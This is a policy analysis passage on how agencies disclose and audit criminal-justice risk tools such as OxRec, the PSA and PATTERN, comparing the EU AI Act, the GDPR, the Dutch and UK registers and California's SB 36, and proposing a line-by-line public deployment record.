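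Public authorities have extra time, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems already in service into compliance, unless a system's design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. This gives services a reason to delay retraining OxRec, although the Dutch inspectors recommended retraining it regularly. A service that retrained it in 2028 might have to meet all the duties immediately, whereas keeping the old Swedish coefficients would give it two more years. Whether new coefficients alone count as a significant change in design is debatable.

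These duties cover much more of the chain than a published formula does. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to people's rights must also suspend it and tell the authorities without undue delay. The Dutch service kept using OxRec for seven months after the Inspectorate's warning, and a duty like this might have led it to stop sooner.

Much of the information will go to regulators instead of the public. The deployer must send the results of the fundamental rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but the article on assessments does not require the deployer to publish them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49* explains that law enforcement systems are registered in a secure, non-public section of the database. Law enforcement can also leave out some entries on the registration form, which are marked in Statewatch's copy, *Annex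 II*. Six months of logs would not have allowed anyone to rerun seven years of OxRec scores, although the deployer must keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader than the GDPR's in that it can apply even when a human makes the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers a decision taken "on the basis of" a system's output. The person can ask about the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That could include the local rules and the official's reason for following or rejecting the score.

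But the article covers only decisions taken by the deployer. In the Dutch courts, the probation service runs OxRec and a judge passes sentence. On a literal reading, the service could say that it only gave advice, and the judge could say that the court never used the system. The SCHUFA ruling closed this gap in the GDPR, and judges may close it here in the same way. EU or national law can also make exceptions to the right.

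The Act addresses one problem with public weights. If a European pretrial office used a general-purpose AI system to rate defendants, it would change the system's purpose and make it high-risk. The office would then legally become the provider. It would have to document the whole system, including the prompt it wrote, and could not just refer to what the model's developer had published. The original provider must help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

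### Whether a points tool counts as AI

All of this applies only to an AI system as the Act defines it. The Dutch probation service told the inspectors that OxRec was not one because it does not keep learning while in use, and the service took no steps to comply. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectorate disagreed. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, but it must infer how to produce its output. The Inspectorate found that OxRec meets this requirement because a statistical method learned its coefficients from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offending was known.

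The inspectors thought that, at first sight, OxRec resembled a system the Act bans, one that predicts crime solely by profiling people. It escapes the ban because a probation officer makes the final assessment, so they classed it as high-risk, with most duties due in August 2030. The probation service has a strong legal reason to insist that officers always decide for themselves, because a finding that they don't could make the tool illegal.

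By contrast, the inspectors concluded that the Act does not apply to the STATIC-99R, the tool for sexual offences, because people devised its rules and it therefore does not infer anything. Yet the inspectors also say that its developers worked out which factors were most closely associated with sexual reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points. It differs from OxRec largely because people turned the statistics into whole numbers. On the inspectors' reasoning, the Act might not apply to the PSA either if a European court adopted that tool, although its developers also chose its factors statistically.

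Bijlsma and colleagues think the Inspectorate was too confident about both tools. They find its reason for excluding the STATIC-99R unconvincing, because the exemption for rules written by people seems meant for simple software such as a database filter. They also see a case for excluding OxRec, because its developers decided in advance which factors to include and how to combine them, and the computer only estimated the weights. If a court required the computer to do more than this, OxRec could fall outside the Act, along with some simple kinds of machine learning.

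The European Commission's guidelines favour the broad reading, but they are not binding, and the final decision rests with the Court of Justice. Bijlsma and colleagues see a real dilemma, because a broad definition could extend the Act to everyday statistical methods in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could leave people unprotected in criminal justice, which the Act expressly lists as high-risk. They also point out that a tool completed on paper is not "machine-based" and so cannot qualify as an AI system. The PSA's developer forbids official scoring by hand, so the PSA would at least meet that requirement.

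A simple tool is easier to check, which is a fair reason to ask less of its developer but not of its deployer. Anyone can add up the STATIC-99R's points, but that doesn't reveal the problems the inspectors found in how the service uses it, such as showing labels without a probability.

The GDPR applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. It requires a data protection impact assessment, a study of the privacy risks, for tools that profile people in this way. The service had none for OxRec, the STATIC-99R or the two companion tools used with it. It had one for its advisory work as a whole, but it did not mention algorithms.

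### OxRec in the Dutch register

The Dutch government runs a public website, the Algorithm Register, where agencies describe the algorithms they use. The Inspectorate did not find OxRec there during its 2025 investigation but still judged the service transparent. The service promised to add an entry by the end of that year. The entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, gives no date of first publication. It was last changed on 16 February 2026, four days after the service stopped using the tool.

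A defendant who had never heard of OxRec could learn a good deal from the entry. It describes the thirteen questions in general terms, gives the exact percentages at which medium and high risk begin, and links to the 2019 validation article. It also explains that staff compare the result with their own view and discuss cases with colleagues.

Some basic facts are missing or misleading. The start date is blank, and the status is "In development", although staff had used the tool since 2018. The field for impact assessments is also blank, but a later entry on the privacy assessment reads "is carried out" in the English version. That version is an automatic translation, so the phrase may mean that the assessment is still under way.

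The entry mentions neither the suspension nor the three coding mistakes, even though it was last edited after the Inspectorate's report. According to the text, all the Dutch probation organisations use OxRec and there is "always meaningful human intervention", although the inspectors had just questioned whether that intervention was meaningful.

A reader could not have found the faults from this entry. It doesn't explain that detained and non-detained people have separate formulas, so nobody would suspect that the software had swapped them. The linked article gives the formulas, but they are not enough to check a real person's result. Someone who believed the code was correct could have written every sentence about the calculation in good faith.

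The United Kingdom has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy, not statute, requires central departments to publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Each record covers who is responsible for the tool, what data and model it uses, how staff use its output, and what the risks are. This describes the tool's use more fully than a formula does, but the deployer writes the record, so a department unaware of coding errors like OxRec's would have left them out.

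### Laws that require repeated testing

California's Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, required counties to validate their pretrial risk tools on local data by 1 July 2021 and to repeat the validation at least every three years. It also required them to check whether a tool works differently for different groups. Skog and Lacoe wrote their study of the PSA in San Francisco to comply with the law.

They found that outcomes differed by race among people with the same failure-to-appear score, and also among people with the same result on the violence flag. Among people with the same score on the new-arrest scale, outcomes differed by sex but not by race. A study done before the city adopted the PSA had found all three predictions adequate, but it did not test for such differences.

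The report also covers steps that a test of the formula could have left out. San Francisco's special rules for certain charges changed the recommendation for 33 per cent of the people who stayed in jail until their case ended, and for 26 per cent of those released. The report gives the dates when these rules changed. In July 2019, for example, the city added five firearm charges to the automatic exclusions. Judges released people by the first arraignment in 70 per cent of cases where the recommendation under the local rules was for release, and in 27 per cent of cases where it was against release.

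These are much better facts about use than the Dutch register offers, though they have limits. The researchers could test predictions only for people whom judges released, and those people had lower scores than those who stayed in jail. Readers have to ask for the full list of offences that count as violent. Three years is also a long time between checks if a county changes its software or matrix in the meantime.

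The US government also publishes the yearly reviews of PATTERN that the First Step Act requires, which have covered both the software and the cut points. But the reviews describe groups of prisoners, so a man with 40 points can learn how many others are in his category but not whether staff entered his own record correctly.

The American laws help the public judge a tool, while the GDPR helps an individual challenge a result. The table compares what each regime reveals at the steps between a person's record and the final decision. For the AI Act, it assumes a law enforcement tool. It uses the OxRec entry as an example of what a register can produce, and the San Francisco report as an example of what SB 36 can produce.

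| Regime | Who gets the information | Recorded input | Score | Category and local rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the two rulings | The person, on request | Which data the deployer used | How the data affected the result | The procedure actually applied | Covered only if automated, or if a third party draws strongly on the score |
| EU AI Act | Mostly regulators | A duty to check relevance | Logs for at least six months | A description of the process | Human oversight, and an explanation on request |
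| Dutch register (OxRec) | Everyone | The questions in outline | A link to the formulas, but no test of the software | The thresholds | A general description without figures |
| UK transparency records | Everyone | A description of the data | A description of the model | No separate test | How staff use the output |
| California SB 36 (San Francisco) | Everyone | The list of violent offences, on request | Accuracy, and differences by race and sex | Effects of the charge rules and dates of changes | How often judges followed the recommendation |
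| First Step Act (PATTERN) | Everyone | Some definitions that staff use | Accuracy and coding errors | Thresholds and their effect on each group | Credit rates fixed by statute |

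## What a disclosure of the whole deployment would contain

None of the laws just compared makes an agency publish, in one place, how it feeds, configures and follows its risk tool. The case for asking agencies to do so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What happens to a person depends on every step between the facts of their life and the official's decision.
2. A published formula settles only one of those steps.
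3. People who contest a score, check a tool or vote on its use need to know about the other steps too.
4. Publishing the formula is therefore not enough for them.

The first premise is too strong. In Calaveras, for example, the hypothetical 30-year-old's pending charge made no difference to his release level. If a judge ignores the report, no earlier step affects the defendant. The argument needs only the weaker premise that any step can change the outcome, and that an outsider needs information about all the steps to tell which ones do in a given court.

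A published formula discloses roughly one step of a deployment. The PSA's developer discloses more than that, because it also sets the threshold for the violence flag and issues a manual on how to read a criminal record. In the Netherlands, the published formula disclosed less than one step, because the probation service's software ran a different calculation.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, question why people should have to understand the models used to judge them, when they often have little choice about it. But the three also think people care about the purposes and results of the whole process, which supports the premise. A better objection is that a competent inspector could check everything in private and publish a verdict. That would work for coding errors, although in the Dutch case the inspectors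 arrived seven years late. It would not work for deciding whether "high" should start at 50 per cent, because that is a value judgement and voters have as much claim to make it as inspectors do.

So the argument still holds with a weaker first premise. It doesn't follow that an agency must reveal everything to everyone, or that the formula isn't worth publishing.

### Same formula, different outcomes, and the reverse

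Imagine that two counties, East and West, each release 1,000 people before trial. The two groups have the same recorded answers, and both counties use the same public formula. On a scale from 1 to 6, 200 people in each county score 5 or 6, 150 score 4, and 650 score lower. East supervises people who score 5 or higher, and its judges follow every recommendation, so it supervises 200 people. West supervises people who score 4 or higher, and its judges also add supervision for one in ten of those who score lower. West therefore supervises 350 + 65 = 415 people, more than twice as many as East, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the formula.

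In another hypothetical pair of counties, North uses the PSA and South uses a secret model with forty questions. Local rules in both require supervision for anyone charged with violence and a text reminder for everyone else, and the judges comply. Each defendant would get the same treatment in either county, so defendants would learn nothing about why the court supervises them if South published its model. This is an extreme case, but the Indiana matrices that put the charge ahead of the score also limit the score's influence, to a lesser degree.

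It matters that North and South treat each person alike. If each county instead followed its own tool and supervised 200 people, with only 120 in common, the totals would match, but 160 people would be supervised in one county and not in the other. The formula would matter for those people, and a report of totals alone would not show this.

### The record, line by line

A deployment record is a public account of how one agency sets up a tool, supplies it with data, acts on its results and changes it over time. It should start with the tool's name, its formula and the decision it is used for. In Broward County, readers could have learned from those entries alone that officials were using a parole score before trial. Six more lines cover the rest of the process. The example entries come from an invented county that released 1,000 people last year.

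| Line | What the agency publishes | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Version, settings, date installed and results on reference cases | Version 4.2, installed 3 March, 200 of 200 cases correct |
| Data | Source, definition and error rate for each factor | Pending charges come from the state court database and end at the plea. Of 400 rechecked answers, 12 were wrong and 9 of those changed a score |
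| Thresholds | Current and past values, reasons and rejected alternatives | Supervision starts at 4. Until June it started at 5, which would have covered 150 fewer people |
| Local rules | The matrix, all charge lists and a dated log of changes | From 1 July, a burglary charge raises the level by one. This would have affected 31 people last year |
| Overrides | Number by direction, reason, group and type of official | Judges added supervision in 90 cases and removed it in 60 |
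| Outcomes | Number of people at each step, and what happened to them | The rules recommended supervision for 350 people, judges ordered it for 380, and police arrested 110 of the 1,000 before trial |

The entries should also agree with each other. Here 350 + 90 − 60 = 380. If the entries did not add up, a reader would have reason to ask the county why.

Any jurisdiction that builds its own PSA software must run 200 test scenarios supplied by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research before using it. A county could publish the results and add a web page where anyone can enter details of an invented person and get a score from the live software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this kind of access, in which an outsider sees only the outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives evidence about the particular system being audited.

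*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who knows a fixed set of test cases can adjust the outputs for them and leave the underlying flaw in place. An auditor should therefore also run fresh cases, on the machines that staff use. If the tool is a language model, its version has to include the prompt and the sampling settings, and the tester has to run each case many times.

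Many counties may already have their scoring error rates. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research offers one spreadsheet that calculates scoring accuracy for each factor and another for an independent reviewer who rechecks randomly selected cases. In its guide, the organization also tells jurisdictions to correct a wrong score under a written procedure and send everyone the new report. The number of reports a county reissued, and how many of those went out before the hearing, would show whether corrections arrive in time to help.

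**Thresholds.** A full disclosure would give the real reason for each threshold, even if it is unflattering. In a footnote to their 2017 report, the developers of the Allegheny tool said that a threshold they used to select the model's variables was "rather arbitrary" and came from trial and error. The ACLU audit opens with that footnote because the threshold could have decided whether a family's history of public benefits counted against them. Few readers would have known to ask about the threshold if the developers had given a more impressive explanation.

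A public matrix lets readers compare a county's local rules with the developer's advice. The PSA guide advises against rules that automatically raise people's release levels, and New Orleans has such a rule. A dated log could show whether officials there had considered the advice and why they didn't follow it.

**Overrides.** An agency needs to count overrides each time a case changes hands, so that a pretrial officer's override isn't mistaken for a judge's. It also needs to count them by group, because overrides can reduce a disparity as well as create one. The ACLU audit cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that hotline staff in Allegheny County made investigation rates less racially unequal than they would have been if staff had always followed the tool.

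**Outcomes.** The PSA's developer also has a template for reporting outcomes. For each pair of scores in the matrix, it shows how many people had those scores and what share of them came to court and avoided arrest. A full account would add the people whom judges detained and those whose charges prosecutors later dropped. Even then, the outcome data will always provide more information about the people a court releases than about those it detains.

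### Who needs which line

In Cobbe and colleagues' model of accountability, an actor owes an account to a particular audience, such as a court, a regulator or the public, and what counts as a good account depends on that audience. They warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a system harder to understand. For example, a spreadsheet of 200 test cases would be of little use to a defendant with a hearing the next morning.

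The defendant needs a private, one-page record of his own case. It would list his answers, the source of each, the recommendation, which different answers would have changed it, and how to get a mistake corrected before the hearing. It should also give the version numbers of the software and local rules, so that his lawyer can find the matching entries in the public record.

The lawyer most needs the definitions and the change log, to argue that staff misread a rule or applied one the county had already replaced. The override figures can also help, because if judges usually drop supervision for people in the client's position, the lawyer can ask why this judge shouldn't do the same.

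An auditor needs material that nobody should publish, including individual case files, access to the live system and the agency's own test results. Voters and their representatives mainly need a page or two summarizing the thresholds, the reasons for them and the outcomes. A county that publishes only that summary has not done enough, because somebody must be able to check it against the detail.

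### Checking the record against known failures

The following entries would have exposed problems from the cases described earlier.

| Problem | Entry that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| OxRec's swapped formulas | Reference cases with and without a period in detention |
| The vague question about Glenn Rodríguez's "notable" disciplinary issues | How often a second assessor gives a different answer to that question |
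| San Francisco recommendations that rested on unproven charges | The list of excluded charges, with the share that ended in a conviction |
| A PATTERN threshold printed as 11 when the analysis used 9 | Reference cases with scores of 9 and 10 |
| Allegheny County's high-risk label for whole households | The rule for combining children's scores, with the share of households labelled high risk by race |
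| Officers who recommended detention when the matrix never does | Separate override counts for officers and judges |
| The overnight change to Grok's instructions | An automatic log of prompt changes |
| Altered answers in Colombia's poverty survey | The number of people at each score near the threshold |

These entries would have helped only if somebody had filled them in honestly and somebody else had read them.

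Some failures would not show in the record. The entry on overrides would leave out the Virginia officer who changed a defendant's answers, and the judge who decides first and cites the score afterwards. The error rate would not count mistakes already in the court database. Finding these problems takes interviews, observation, or a comparison with evidence from outside the agency, such as the defendant's own papers.

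Keeping records can also change what people do. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Twenty-three reported that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. But 58 respondents thought record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was for the better. The researchers recruited respondents online from many industries, and most had five years' experience or less, so the numbers can't be applied to courts. Still, the responses suggest that auditors should sometimes arrive unannounced.

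Even a complete and accurate record doesn't establish whether a decision was right. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write software, argues that a traced record cannot settle whether an action was justified. A county could document perfectly that it supervises everyone with a score of 4, and the supervision might still be unfair.

### What earlier proposals cover

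The best-known form of AI documentation is the model card, a short document describing a trained model's intended use, test data, performance and limitations. It covers the formula and some of the evidence for it. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards and found that they gave only basic version numbers and modification dates, and that none explained how the developers made the model's predictions interpretable. Even a perfect card written by the developer could not include a county's thresholds or overrides.

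Other proposals cover more than the model. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll argues that accountability requires knowing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. This would cover the reasons for a threshold as well as its value. Cobbe and colleagues go furthest, drawing on the way English courts review official decisions. They want records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects, so that a reviewer can examine both a single decision and the process that produced it. They also describe "unwitting opacity", in which staff fail to record something because they don't realise it matters. A fixed list of items to record partly remedies this.

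Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need "outside-the-box" access as well as access to the model's outputs and inner workings. Outside-the-box access includes source code, documentation, internal test results and details of the deployment. The OxRec inspection supports their argument, because it depended on access to the source code.

Many US jurisdictions adopted pretrial risk tools in the hope of jailing fewer poor, low-risk defendants. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson argue that the local frameworks that turn risk estimates into recommendations contain important moral judgements and escape proper public scrutiny. The lines on thresholds and local rules respond to that criticism, but no general regulation requires a disclosure to include them. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that criminal justice lacks the kind of rules that other areas of law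 have for risk assessment, on matters such as criteria, peer review and judicial review.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus on the system in use. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the EU's AI Act, one of which documents a whole application, including its connections to other systems and how it handles errors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for deployers, such as how they know when to withdraw a model. *Policy Cards* (2025) argues that existing documents describe how developers trained or tested a system but leave out the binding rules for its use, and proposes writing those rules in a form software can read. This would suit a release conditions matrix well, because if a county published the same file its software reads, the posted rules and the applied rules could not differ.

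The remaining proposals concern change over time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would tie each approved version and its settings to a specific deployment, so that a reviewer can determine what was running when a disputed result occurred. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a company had evaluated was the one it was serving. It proposes tests for deciding when a change in behaviour should trigger disclosure, and legal protection for outsiders who run such checks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats a system's profile as invalid after a material change. If that rule applied to risk tools, a county could not keep advertising "200 of 200 cases correct" after installing new software. The Dutch Inspectorate similarly recommended in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*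 that the code be verified again after every change.

These newer proposals mostly cover AI systems and the organisations that run them. A court that adopted them would probably still have to add the figures on overrides for each group and on what happened to defendants.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

A detailed record could help people cheat the tool. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) advises care in exposing audit trails, because an adversary might use them to learn how an algorithm works and attack it. The thresholds and charge lists are especially sensitive, but officers can learn them by using the tool, and outsiders need them to spot overbooking. The objection to disclosure is stronger for tools based on interviews, such as Colombia's poverty survey. An agency using such a tool could fairly keep its fraud checks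 secret, and perhaps its weights too, as long as an independent auditor has both.

Most of the record belongs to the deployer, so a company can't plausibly claim a county's override rate as its intellectual property. Yet Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because a third party owned the system.

The reference cases are a harder problem. If a secret tool adds up points for 20 yes-or-no questions and reports the total, anyone with access to a public test page could work out every weight in 21 trials, by entering one person with no "yes" answers and then 20 people with a different single "yes" each. A company that depends on secrecy will therefore resist such a page, with good reason. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors access while protecting trade secrets, such as remote access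 that doesn't allow copying, secure rooms at the company's offices, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. These protect the company well, but a defendant still has to trust the auditor. Where liberty is at stake and a public formula predicts about as well, a court can avoid the problem by using the public formula.

Published counts can reveal information about people in small groups even when those groups' figures are withheld. Suppose a county reports that judges were stricter than recommended in 40 cases, 31 involving white defendants and 7 involving Black defendants, and withholds the figure for Native American defendants, the only other group. Anyone can subtract and get 2, and in a small town, neighbours may know who those two people are. To prevent this, the county would have to withhold a second figure or combine several years of data.

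Either solution makes unfair treatment of a small group harder to see, and small groups may need the check most. Pooling several counties gives larger numbers but can create or hide a disparity, as in the earlier example of the strict and lenient counties. An auditor who sees the full table in confidence can look for a pattern and publish a finding without the numbers behind it. This is a reasonable compromise, though the group concerned has to accept a conclusion it can't check.

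A rural county with two pretrial officers can't produce a research report every year, but much of the record takes little work. The developer writes the reference cases once for all agencies, the software can count overrides, and posting a dated matrix takes minutes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research tells jurisdictions that they need no special expertise to check their own implementation beyond familiarity with the pretrial system.

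Outcome figures from a small county are imprecise, however carefully the county collects them. If police arrest 10 of the 100 people a county releases in a year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying arrest rate runs from about 6 to 17 per cent. A state agency could pool the outcomes from all its counties and publish the results beside each county's rules. If neither the county nor the state can afford to check whether a tool works, that is a reason to doubt that the county should use it.

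Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whom Cobbe and colleagues quote, argue for holding systems accountable by "looking across them" instead of only inside them. They also criticize transparency more broadly, because seeing a system doesn't give anyone the power to change it. This applies to a full deployment record as much as to a formula. Rodríguez, for instance, could see the error on his form but couldn't get it corrected. Disclosure can make matters worse if an agency answers every complaint by pointing out that the information is public. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that weak audits can win public trust that a system doesn't deserve.

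Adding to the record would not answer this objection, which concerns what happens after someone reads the record. Cobbe and colleagues accept that an account is meaningful only if its audience can impose consequences. For a risk tool, these could include a duty to rescore a person before the hearing, a deadline for replying to an auditor, and automatic suspension when the software fails a reference case. A legislature that required the record but none of these measures would mainly help journalists and researchers, who can do a lot with the record but can't reopen a case.

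### Tools that an agency should drop

Some critics would rather abolish a tool than document it. If the outcome it predicts is itself suspect, better records will describe the problem but not fix it. The ACLU audit raises this doubt about the Allegheny tool, which predicts whether the child welfare agency will remove a child from home. The score influences whom the agency investigates, and an investigation can lead to a removal, so the tool can help cause the event it predicts. The auditors ask how anyone could then measure its errors. A high accuracy figure in the outcomes line might only mean that the agency keeps acting on the tool's predictions.

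Green's criticism of risk assessment as a route to reform supports the same objection, and a careful public record might give a bad tool undeserved respectability. Defenders can reply that officials will still make these decisions without the tool, usually with fewer records. They can add that the record may supply evidence for abandoning the tool, for example if overrides are common and outcomes are no better than before. This reply answers people who object that a tool performs badly, but not those who believe that nobody should lose their liberty because of what similar people did in the past, since nothing in the record could change their minds.

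Before an agency adopts a tool, it should explain why it wants one and what result would make it stop using it, and plan how staff would work without it. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch inspectors thought it logical to pause OxRec if the service could not repair it soon, but the service told them that a pause would be very harmful to its operations. By then OxRec had been compulsory for years, and stopping was much harder than it would have been in 2018.
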